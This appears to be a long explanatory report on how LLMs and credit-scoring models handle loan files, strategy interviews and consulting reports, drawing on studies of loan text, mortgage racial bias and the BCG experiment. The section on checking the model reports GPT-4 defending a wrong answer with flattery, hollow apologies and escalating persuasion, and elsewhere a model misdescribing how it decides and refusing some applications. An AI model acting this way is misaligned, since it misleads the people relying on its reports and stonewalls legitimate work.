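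Memos about small firms are easier to get right in some ways. A small firm's file is usually shorter than the annual report of a company like Boeing. A model is also unlikely to know anything about a local pallet maker from its training, which removes one source of information from the wrong period, though the file itself may mix documents from several years. The loan officer can also call the owner, which an outside investor usually can't do.

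The largest difference is that Luo's program compared claims with official filings, while the source for a claim in a credit memo may itself be secondhand. If the file holds only the summary of the pallet maker's call, a check will mark "The supermarket contract is secured" as verified.

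## Loan applications: what the text signals and how models misread it

Besides facts to check, the pallet maker's loan file may include a letter from the owner and a page of notes by the loan officer. A lender can treat the wording of both as evidence. A credit-scoring model can learn from past loans whether borrowers who wrote in a certain way, or whom officers described in a certain way, tended to repay. It can do this even when nobody could check any of the statements in the text.

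### What the wording adds

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, studied loan officers' notes from a Chinese bank. After each visit, the officer described their overall impression of the borrower and the borrower's willingness to repay, assets and debts. The officers wrote an average of 210 words about borrowers who later repaid and 164 about those who later defaulted. They couldn't know who would default, but they may have found fewer good things to write about the weaker borrowers.

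*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined 231,144 loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, an American website where individuals lent to each other. Lenders saw each borrower's credit grade and a description in the borrower's own words. They funded 8.4% of the requests, and 35.3% of the funded loans defaulted. Among borrowers with similar finances, those who wrote more, made fewer spelling and grammar mistakes and sounded more positive were more likely to get a loan.

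What persuades lenders doesn't necessarily predict repayment, though. Descriptions in funded loan applications averaged 222 words, compared with 194 for the rest. But among the borrowers who got loans, those who defaulted had written more (235 words) than those who repaid (215). These are raw averages, so other differences between the borrowers may explain some of the gap. Still, a long text from a Chinese loan officer was a good sign, while one from an American borrower was, if anything, a bad sign. A lender can't learn a rule about wording from one kind of document and apply it to another.

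### From words to a number

Before a credit-scoring model can use a text, software has to turn it into a list of numbers. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of doing this. The simplest, a topic model, estimates how much of a text belongs to each of 30 topics and ignores word order. BERT, an older Google language model that does not write replies, did best in most of their comparisons. It represents a text as 768 numbers, none of which stands for honesty or debt. It also takes each word's neighbors into account, so "overdue" can count differently after "no" than after "several".

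The researchers put these numbers beside 18 ordinary variables, such as the loan amount and the age of the firm. A small neural network then calculated a probability of default, p, for each borrower. During training, software adjusts the network to reduce the average of

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. For a borrower who defaulted, a prediction of 10% gives a loss of 2.30 and a prediction of 50% gives 0.69. Training therefore favors any feature of the wording that separated past defaulters from the others. That feature may reflect the borrower, or only the habits of the officer who visited the riskier part of town.

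### ChatGPT's version of the officers' notes

The bank made 2,460 short-term loans to small businesses between December 2008 and July 2009, and 60 of the borrowers defaulted. Wu's team gave each loan officer's assessment to the version of ChatGPT available in February 2023. They told it that the bank planned to lend to the borrower, and asked for one list of factors supporting repayment and another of factors that could lead to default. The team then trained credit-scoring models on the officers' text, on ChatGPT's output and on both.

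The table shows two measures of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. PRAUC depends more on whether the borrowers with the highest scores defaulted. Guessing would give a PRAUC of about 0.024, the share of defaulters in the data.

| Information used (text processed with BERT) | AUC | PRAUC |
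|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variables only | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| Variables and officers' text | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Variables and ChatGPT's version | 0.710 | 0.099 |
| Variables and both texts | 0.738 | 0.253 |

ChatGPT's version improved the overall ranking but made it much worse at the top, where the riskiest borrowers should be. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT weakened the strongest warnings by softening the officers' language. Using both texts gave the best result on both measures, so lenders have good reason to keep the officer's original.

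The differences rest on only about 18 defaulters in a test group of 738 borrowers. If the bank had refused the 165 borrowers with the highest scores, it would have caught 54% of the defaulters using ChatGPT's version and 48% using the officers' text, a difference of one borrower. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.7 with so few defaulters has a margin of error of about ±0.14. The comparison between the texts is more precise than that because both describe the same borrowers, but the 0.043 difference in AUC could still be due to chance.

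Wu and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT's version would earn the bank more in most cases, but their figures give a bank little reason to rely on this. ChatGPT's version earned more only when the bank refused more than about 70 of the 738 borrowers, and its advantage was largest at 350 to 380 refusals, around half of the total. Profit was highest with fewer than 20 refusals, and in that range the officers' text generally earned more. If the bank had refused 165 borrowers, about 155 of those refusals would have been wrong.

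The choice of LLM also mattered. A GPT-4 version from August 2023 gave an AUC of 0.718. Two Chinese models of the same period, ChatGLM2 and Baichuan2, gave 0.633, which is worse than using the officers' text unchanged. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may preserve the warnings better, but a lender would have to test that on its own loans.

### What the rewriting removed and added

In one published example, the borrower, a dealer in metal building materials, repaid his loan. The loan officer had estimated his stock "cautiously", so it was probably worth more than the figure in the file. ChatGPT listed this point in his favor as a risk, because the stock might be worth too little to cover the loan. It also left out his security deposit at a guarantee company and the good reports from the managers of the marketplace where he traded. The prompt had asked for factors that could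 lead to default, so ChatGPT had to produce some even for a borrower with a clean record.

The other borrower defaulted. The officer had noted that several late credit card payments had lowered his credit rating. ChatGPT kept both details but added that he had "a stable social status and some resources", which has no basis in the published extract. It dropped his marketing experience and the officer's finding that the money customers owed him matched what he had said. A reviewer who read only ChatGPT's version would not know that anyone had checked his statements against other evidence.

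Across all the files, ChatGPT's texts averaged 355 words, compared with 209 for the officers'. ChatGPT wrote more about borrowers who later defaulted (406 words) than about those who repaid (354), the reverse of the officers' pattern. Tentative words made up 3.0% of its text about defaulters, compared with 0.7% in the originals. Models often drop a speaker's hedges when they summarize a call, but here ChatGPT added its own because the prompt asked what *could* go wrong. A "may" in such a text therefore doesn't show that the officer had doubts.

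The list of risks accounts for most of the gain in AUC. Adding only that list to the ordinary variables gave an AUC of 0.706, while adding only the list of strengths gave 0.662, slightly less than the officers' text. The researchers identified the most influential words using LIME, a method that removes words at random and records how the prediction changes. In the officers' text, the fifteen most influential words, including "honest" and "repay", all lowered the predicted risk. In ChatGPT's version, "repay" raised it, because the word tended to appear in phrases about how the borrower might be unable to repay. A bank that changes the prompt or the LLM that prepares its texts should therefore retrain and retest the credit-scoring model that uses them.

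### When the borrower uses a model too

The owner of the pallet firm can also ask an LLM to write her letter. Cong and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Prosper's borrowers had been able to do this. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to rewrite the old descriptions so that they were clear and compelling and made the borrower sound trustworthy.

The rewritten descriptions were 18% longer and had 65% fewer mistakes per word. The schooling needed to follow them rose from about 10.5 years to 15.7. People who rated 120 of the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10 were on average 1.45 points more willing to lend after the rewrite.

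Some of the rewrites changed more than the style. A banker applying for a small loan had written that he probably wouldn't keep it "for the full term", which matters to a lender who counts on three years of interest. The rewrite mentions only that he would keep the loan for at least 9 to 12 months. In another rewrite, a monthly income of $3,700 became "commendable" and allowed for "ample liquidity", although income alone can't show how much money is left after expenses.

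The rewriting also made the descriptions more alike, especially among borrowers with good credit grades, whose texts had varied the most. In the original data, mistakes counted almost three times as heavily against borrowers with low credit scores as against those with high scores (coefficients of −0.355 and −0.122), and length and tone also mattered most for borrowers with low scores. A carefully written description was one of the few ways these borrowers could stand out, and they lose that advantage once an LLM can write one for everybody.

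Cong's team then trained a credit-scoring model to play the part of a lender who wants the highest return.

| | Bad approvals | Wrong rejections | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers write without an LLM | 6.78% | 21.68% | 23.9% |
| Borrowers use one, lender doesn't adapt | 15.09% | 18.94% | 14.5% |
| Borrowers use one, lender adapts | 12.19% | 19.87% | 20.6% |

A lender who ignored the text earned 14.4%, so a lender who kept reading it the old way gained almost nothing from it. After retraining on rewritten descriptions, the simulated lender relied more on hard data such as credit grades and recovered much of the lost return, but bad approvals remained well above their original level.

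Nearly every borrower in the simulation had a better chance of funding with an LLM than without, regardless of how many others used one. Borrowers therefore had little reason to avoid using one. As a result, someone who writes an honest letter with a few mistakes may look worse than before, simply because everyone else's letter is now polished.

The simulation probably overstates the loss in some ways. One model rewrote every description from nearly the same prompt, whereas real borrowers use different models and add details when asked. Lenders had also turned down more than nine in ten of the requests, so the team had to estimate whether those applicants would have repaid. Even before the rewriting, the text added little by one measure, raising the AUC only from 74.1% to 75.0%, and part of that gain came from a more advanced credit-scoring model.

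A bank whose officers visit their borrowers is better protected than Prosper's lenders were, because the officers can ask about the statements in an owner's letter and disregard how well it is written. If the letter describes the supermarket contract as a "firm commitment", the officer can ask on the next call who made the commitment and when. A spoken answer is harder to polish than a letter, so it is more likely to keep a qualifier like her "more or less".

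### The same application with a different race

An LLM that recommends a lending decision may also react to information that should not affect it. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested this with 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, varying the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790) but keeping income, debts, property value and everything else the same. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to recommend approval or refusal and an interest rate.

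The analysis fits the equation

y = β₁ × credit score + β₂ × Black + φ + u

to the 6,000 answers. Here y is the recommendation, "Black" is 1 or 0, and u is the remaining error. The term φ is a separate constant for each original application, so β₂ compares only versions of the same application. It came to −0.085 for approval, meaning that GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the applicant was Black. An increase of 61 points in the credit score (one standard deviation) raised approval by 4.3 percentage points. The effect of race was therefore as large as that of a credit score lower by

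(0.085 / 0.043) × 61 ≈ 120 points.

This figure is so high partly because GPT-4 Turbo's approvals depended so little on the credit score. The average across the models the team tested was about 52 points. GPT-4 Turbo's gap in interest rates was 0.35 percentage points, equal to about 30 points of credit score. The gaps were wider for weaker applicants. With a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be recommended for approval and would pay about $35,000 more in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

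All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, so they showed no clear gap. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of applications from Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those from white applicants. When it did answer, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often. Its refusals often cited fair-lending rules, but they could make Black applicants wait longer if a bank's software sets unanswered applications aside.

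Few lenders would give an LLM a field marked "race", but loan files contain names and addresses, which can signal it. When Bowen's team removed the field and added names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, the approval gap was 1.3 percentage points and the interest gap 0.10. With cities instead of names, the interest gap was 0.06 and the difference in approvals was not significant. These effects are much smaller than those of the explicit label, but they show that deleting the race field does not make a file neutral.

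Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced its interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. A reference to fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. The team tested both instructions on applications that stated the applicant's race, so the results don't show whether either would remove the smaller effect of names.

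In a separate sample of 1,000 approved mortgages, Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in late payments between Black and white borrowers. This is weak evidence that race would not have helped the model predict late payments, because the margin of error was about 8 percentage points either way. The pricing result is clearer. Without the race field, GPT-4 Turbo's rates for Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property. With the field, Black borrowers' rates were 0.43 percentage points higher than white borrowers' after the same adjustment.

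The team ran the main tests in April 2024. In slides of the same title for a conference in January 2026, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) still present GPT-4 Turbo's results as the main finding. The figure of 8.5 percentage points does not measure the bias of a current model, which could be smaller, larger or in another direction. The method is still useful, because a bank can make matched copies of its own past applications, change only the names, and run them through the model and prompt it uses.

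### Reasons that sound right

Before the mortgage test, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals", but the test showed that they did. A model's description of how it makes decisions may not match how it actually makes them.

The same problem arises when a bank asks an LLM to explain a refusal. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader and faithful if it names what moved the score. An LLM given a file and a low score can easily find something in the file that would justify a refusal, but that may not be what lowered the score. In ChatGPT's versions of the Chinese loan assessments, the fifteen most influential words and phrases included "his" and "it means". A bank could not give those as reasons in a letter, so an LLM asked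 to write one would probably choose a more sensible reason, such as late payments, and misstate the cause.

Suppose the bank refuses the pallet maker because its credit-scoring model counted an old loan that she has already repaid. Her file also shows that three large customers paid late in the spring, and the LLM drafts a letter giving those late payments as the reason. This sounds right to her, so she offers discounts for early payment, waits six months and applies again. Her score barely changes because the old loan is still in the data. If the letter had named the loan, she could have sent proof of repayment the same day. Where the law requires lenders to give reasons, the false one may also satisfy a hurried reviewer, since the late payments are in the file.

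The reviewer can test the reason given in the letter by changing a copy of the file and recalculating the score. She first removes the late payments, then restores them and removes the old loan. If only removing the old loan raises the score much, the letter is wrong to blame the late payments. Testing one change at a time can miss causes that work together, so she may also need to try combinations. The LLM can still write the letter, but the reasons in it should come from these calculations.

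## Strategy work: when interviews and numbers disagree

A lender can test the reason for a refusal by changing a copy of the file and recalculating the score, but a strategy recommendation has no such score. In the distributor case, the consultancy has a spreadsheet of past sales and notes from twenty interviews, and the interviews may be the only way to find out what the sales figures mean.

### One remark in twenty interviews

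Suppose the manufacturer charges €100 for a product that costs €80 to make, and is considering raising the price by 5%. Distributors normally buy 10,000 units a month, but for the last three months they have bought 12,000. One distributor says, "We heard about the increase, so we're filling the warehouse." From the sales figures alone, demand would seem to be growing, and this would look like a good time to raise the price.

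If the others are doing the same, they have bought 6,000 units early. In the three months after the increase, they will need only 30,000 − 6,000 = 24,000 units, even if none of them leaves. Extending the trend in the spreadsheet gives 36,000. At the new margin of €25 a unit, the manufacturer would earn €600,000 in that quarter instead of €900,000.

A model that summarizes the interviews by how often each theme came up might produce this:

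| Theme | Distributors who raised it |
|---|---|
| Delivery times | 11 |
| Payment terms | 9 |
| Competitors' prices | 7 |
| Rising orders | 4 |

The remark about the warehouse is one of the four under "rising orders". The other three distributors said business was good, so the one remark that casts doubt on the sales figures now seems to confirm them. If the slide has room for only three themes, the remark disappears.

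Counting is a sensible way to find out how common an opinion is, but a fact about the market can matter even if only one person mentions it. This distributor may be mistaken or unusual, so the consultancy should phone a few others and ask how much stock they hold. It will do that only if somebody notices the remark, so it could ask the model to quote any remark that offers another explanation for a figure the recommendation depends on.

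### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on what happens when consultants use a model on a case of this kind. The participants were 758 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and the model was GPT-4 as of April 2023. The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023.

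About half of the consultants (373) worked on a case about Kleding, an invented clothing company with one brand each for men, women and children. They had to tell the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and the case had one correct answer. They were given notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed how they should interpret it.

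Everyone first solved a similar case without AI. The researchers then divided the consultants at random into three groups for the Kleding case.

| | No GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

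The designers tested the case beforehand to make sure that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. The experiment therefore shows how often consultants recovered from a wrong answer, not how often GPT-4 misled them in their ordinary work. Most still reached the correct answer, but about 14 fewer in every 100 did so with GPT-4 alone than without it.

The training lasted about 30 minutes and, according to BCG, included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for such problems. BCG suggests that the training made people overconfident, but this is a guess, and the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is not significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.08). Still, there is no sign that the training helped, which is discouraging for a firm that relies on a short course to prevent such mistakes.

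The coherence scores may be the more worrying result for reviewers of consultants' work. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. Among the wrong recommendations, those written with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those written without it, after adjustment for differences between the consultants. That would put the wrong GPT-4 recommendations at about 7, while correct recommendations written without GPT-4 averaged 6.0. The estimate is rough because only about 20 consultants without GPT-4 got the answer wrong. But a partner who judged drafts mainly by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a correct one written without it.

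The other 385 consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, planned its launch and wrote the marketing copy. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished about 25% faster and received higher ratings for quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier", because a model may do well on one task and badly on another that seems equally hard to a consultant. A consultant who has just received good shoe ideas therefore has little warning that the model may fail on the next question.

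### Newer models on business cases

These percentages are for GPT-4 in spring 2023, and a current model might well solve the Kleding case on the first attempt. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues gave newer models 615 questions from 238 business school cases in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). They turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and another model graded the answers against it.

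| | Share of checklist points met | Answers that met every point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

OpenAI's models gained roughly 23 percentage points on the first measure over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for every leading model in the test, so a second model could often supply what the first one missed.

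The first column gives every point equal weight, so in a case like Kleding's, an answer could recommend the wrong brand and still meet most of the checklist by describing all three brands well and quoting the right figures. The second column is too strict, because the missing point may be trivial. Neither column shows how often an answer missed the one fact that should have changed its recommendation.

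The models in that test also received the whole case at once, whereas consultants have to find out much of what they need by asking. In *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model sees only the client's opening problem and must question an interviewer, played by another model, to get the rest of the facts. Its 423 cases are adapted from materials that business students use to prepare for consulting interviews.

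Skill at answering questions did not reliably carry over to these interviews. Yang and colleagues tried nine ways of organizing the model's work, including one in which the model drafts an answer, criticizes it and revises it. With both main models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, this method came first or tied for first on complex reasoning questions but last on the consulting cases. Both models are fairly old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The set-up still resembles real projects, where a consultant who never asks about stock levels may never hear about the full warehouses.

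Neither study included a consultant who had to decide whether to accept the model's answer. Better models should give consultants fewer wrong answers to catch. The results don't show whether consultants would catch a larger share of the remaining mistakes, which could be harder to see.

### Asking the model to check itself

Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the experiment, studied conversations in which consultants questioned GPT-4's answer in a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's recommendation about the clothing brands by asking for clarification, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing.

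Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants, the same number that had GPT-4 for the Kleding case. If these are the same people, only 72 of them, about 30%, tried to validate the answer. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, which probably came from all 244 consultants, since 72 people would have had to write about 60 each in about half an hour.

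GPT-4 generally responded to a challenge by defending its first recommendation. Randazzo and colleagues describe three stages:

1. After the first questions, the replies contained more statistics and analysis in support of the same conclusion.
2. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologized, praised the consultant's input and promised to be thorough, but kept the conclusion.
3. If the consultant still objected, the replies combined more kinds of persuasion, such as displays of careful calculation, appeals to logic and talk of what "we" could achieve.

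In one reply, GPT-4 apologized for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data. A consultant could mistake an apology like this for a correction. After seeing an apology for a small mistake and a recalculated figure, the consultant may conclude that the model has checked the recommendation too.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", which suggests more intent than the conversations can show. If a consultant asks GPT-4 to justify its choice, a list of supporting figures directly answers the request. The study also covers one model from 2023 on one case, and newer models may give way more easily. That may not be better, because a model that changes its answer whenever someone objects doesn't help a consultant whose objection is wrong.

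Both problems arise because the consultant is using the model's replies as evidence about its own answer. BCG notes that GPT-4 produced its rationale after the recommendation and did not derive the recommendation from it. Many participants told BCG they found the rationale very convincing. Asking for more reasons therefore produces more text of the same kind, while the interview notes that contradict the answer remain unread.

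Randazzo and colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat, and companies to have separate models criticize the output. A second model, like a human reviewer, would need the spreadsheet and the notes as well as the recommendation. Even then it could miss a lot, as GPT-5 missed many of the changed meanings in Ramnath and colleagues' summaries. In the distributor case, the consultant could find the remark in a few minutes by searching the transcripts herself for "order", "stock" and "warehouse".

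### Invented references in delivered reports

The best-documented failure in a consultancy's delivered work involved false references. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte to review the rules and software it uses to penalize welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte worked on the review from December 2024 to June 2025, and the department published the report in July. Newsday (2025) reported that the report cost 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000), cited academic papers that did not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

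Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted journalists. On 22 August 2025, the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four academic sources. Two were books supposedly written by the same legal scholar and published by the same press in the same year. Five days later, the newspaper asked about court cases too, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

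Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Australian Department of Finance later released. Its team had used models in three ways:

- With the client's consent, it used a tool based on ChatGPT to analyze the code of the welfare software.
- At the end of the project, it used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own tool, MyAssist, to complete and format the citations.
- It used the same two tools to shorten a summary of a court case. The input was a summary that the team had already prepared.

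A model asked to complete a citation may make up the missing details, and a model asked to shorten a summary doesn't have the text of the judgment to quote from, though both tasks probably seemed like minor editing. The letter does not say whether the false quotation arose when the summary was shortened.

People had reviewed the output, correcting some errors and missing others. Deloitte wrote that everyone on the team had been trained in the responsible use of AI, including the importance of checking outputs against source materials. It didn't say in the letter how many references the reviewers looked up or how long they spent on them. After the newspaper's questions, Deloitte checked the report again and found further errors. The department published a corrected version in early October, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee.

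*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a later case, in which a report on nurse and doctor shortages for a Canadian province attached real researchers' names to studies that did not exist. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported similar problems in several PwC publications from 2024 to 2026.

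### False facts and wrong conclusions

A conclusion can be right even if a reference cited for it is invented. In the Australian case, The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* reported the government's statement that the corrections did not affect Deloitte's recommendations, which included upgrading the software and creating a separate system for vulnerable people. This is plausible because the review dealt largely with policy and computer code, which a false footnote about legal theory may not have influenced. But the government had commissioned the report and was already acting on it, so its statement is weaker evidence than an independent review would be. If removing a source does not change a report's conclusions, the source may have been included mainly to make the report look well researched.

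KPMG's errors went beyond its references. In June 2026 it withdrew its October 2025 report on companies' use of AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, writes that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said the report described their use of AI incorrectly. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, identified the errors and attributed them to a model. Although the report was not advice to a client, a company that copied one of its supposed successes would have been relying on a false account.

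Outsiders could find all these errors, since a legal scholar knows which books a colleague has written and a railway knows what software it uses. A wrong conclusion drawn from real sources is much harder to detect from outside, because the interviews are usually confidential and the client can't see how different advice would have turned out. None of these cases shows a client making a bad decision because a model overlooked an interview, but such a failure would seldom become public. Invented references are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases.

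The checks that would have caught the errors in Deloitte's report would not have helped with the Kleding case, where a wrong recommendation could quote the spreadsheet accurately and cite real interviews. Similarly, a reviewer who checks every source in the report on the price increase will find that the order figures match the spreadsheet and that four distributors did mention rising orders, but she will find the problem only if she reads what the fourth distributor said.

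## Loan officers with the final say

In lending, unlike in strategy work, researchers can compare a system's recommendation with what happened after a loan officer overrode it. Nearly all the systems in these studies are credit-scoring models, so the studies are good evidence on how people use the final say but only indirect evidence on LLMs.

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Suppose a credit-scoring model makes the right recommendation on 900 of 1,000 applications, and an officer overrides it on 100. If s is the share of her overrides that are right, the number of correct decisions changes by

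100s − 100(1 − s) = 100(2s − 1).

The system is wrong about one application in ten. If an officer overrode 100 of 1,000 decisions at random, she would correct about 10 errors and make about 90 new ones, so accuracy would fall from 90% to about 82%. To improve accuracy, she must be right in more than half of her overrides, so she needs to have information the system lacks or be able to tell when it is wrong.

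Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomized experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting, though the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) found that a machine-learning model was also much better than loan officers at using hard information, such as accounting figures. But both studies compared a model with people, and a bank that keeps its loan officers needs to know how well the two work together.

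### A lender that brought its officers back

One small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province has tried all three arrangements. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then regulators capped the lender's interest rate at 24%, which limited how much it could charge to cover high risks. Competition also pushed it towards a broader set of borrowers, for whom soft information probably mattered more. The lender hired experienced officers from other institutions and gave them the final say.

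*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI is a credit-scoring system that draws on more than 20,000 variables and uses methods such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its report on each application recommends approval or refusal, and gives an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it recommends refusal. The lender assigns each application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application, then makes the decision and records the reasons.

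The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved. On average, the officers approved 161,846 yuan instead of the 126,947 in the AI's report, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed about 25 months for repayment instead of 17.

Chen and colleagues measure what the officer contributed to each loan as

contribution = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent.

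The average contribution was +0.209%. The officers did better than the AI's advice on 57% of the loans and worse on 43%, with a long tail of large losses.

The officers' average contribution depends partly on how Chen and colleagues treat the AI's refusals. They assume the lender would have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate, which lowers the average interest rate in the AI-only calculation from 18.15% to 16.39%. Using the AI's own recommended rates instead would raise the estimated profit on its terms and make the officers' contribution smaller, perhaps negative.

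The officers earned more partly because they lent more. Average profit was about 9% higher on their terms than on the AI's, but they approved 27% more credit. They earned roughly 8.1 yuan per 100 yuan of approved credit, compared with 9.5 on the AI's terms. A lender with money to spare might be happy with the officers' terms, while one with limited funds could prefer the AI's smaller loans.

### What helped and what hurt

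The differences between loans matter more than the averages. The table shows how much an officer's contribution changed in different circumstances, in percentage points of the amount lent. On 1 July 2024, the lender began to judge officers on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of those loans, with equal weight on each. Before that, it had not explicitly included loan quality when judging officers.

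| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment discussed business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment mentioned family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
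| Officer and borrower shared a hometown | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application came from a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested data the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision fell in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
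| Decision fell near a national holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

Soft information helped most when it explained something the figures left unexplained. One officer learned that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation, which was now finished. Another noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. An officer can learn such facts in a 30-minute conversation, but a credit-scoring model may have no variable for them.

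Personal ties could help or hurt. Officers did slightly better on loans that came through a referral, which included someone's opinion of the borrower. A shared hometown was associated with much worse results, probably because it made officers more lenient. Officers also rarely travel to the remote areas to check on the employees who prepare applications, so the accounts they get of borrowers there may be flattering.

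The lender displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who were behind their colleagues made worse decisions. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, so officers were under steady pressure to move on to the next one. Results were also worse from 10 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m., when officers approved the most loans.

Chen and colleagues interpret the poor results on borrowers with several loans as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a system even when it performs better. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But an officer can mishandle a complicated set of debts without distrusting the AI. Officers who asked for business permits or accounts that the AI had already processed may not have distrusted it either. The result for those requests became much weaker (−0.20, not significant) when the researchers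 considered all the circumstances together, so it doesn't justify keeping officers away from the original documents.

The new evaluation seems to have made officers more careful with friends and more attentive to soft information, while the effects of busy hours and complicated debts grew worse. The lender also separated its lending decisions from its sales operation around the same time, so the evaluation may not be the only cause of the improvements. All these circumstances together leave most of the variation unexplained. Each one, combined with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explains only about 1% to 2% of it.

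Three assistants sorted 2,000 of the officers' comments by topic, and the team used those to train BERT, a language model, to sort the rest. If BERT missed mentions of family support equally often in good and bad loans, the true benefit is probably larger than the table shows.

### The profit that nobody observed

The lender knows only what it earned on the officers' terms, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate what it would have earned on the AI's. They assume that a borrower would have drawn the same share of a smaller or larger credit line, and would have defaulted on the AI's terms if they defaulted on the officer's.

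In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu treats the assumption about defaults as the most troubling. Suppose the AI recommends lending the pallet maker €50,000 and the officer lends €200,000. The firm can't manage the larger payments, and the lender loses 30% of the money, or €60,000. The method assumes that the firm would also have defaulted on the smaller loan, for a loss of €15,000, so it puts the officer's contribution at (−60,000 + 15,000) / 200,000 = −22.5%. If the firm would have repaid the €50,000 and earned the lender €4,000, the true figure is −32%. The method therefore understates the harm in the cases where the officer's larger loan causes the default.

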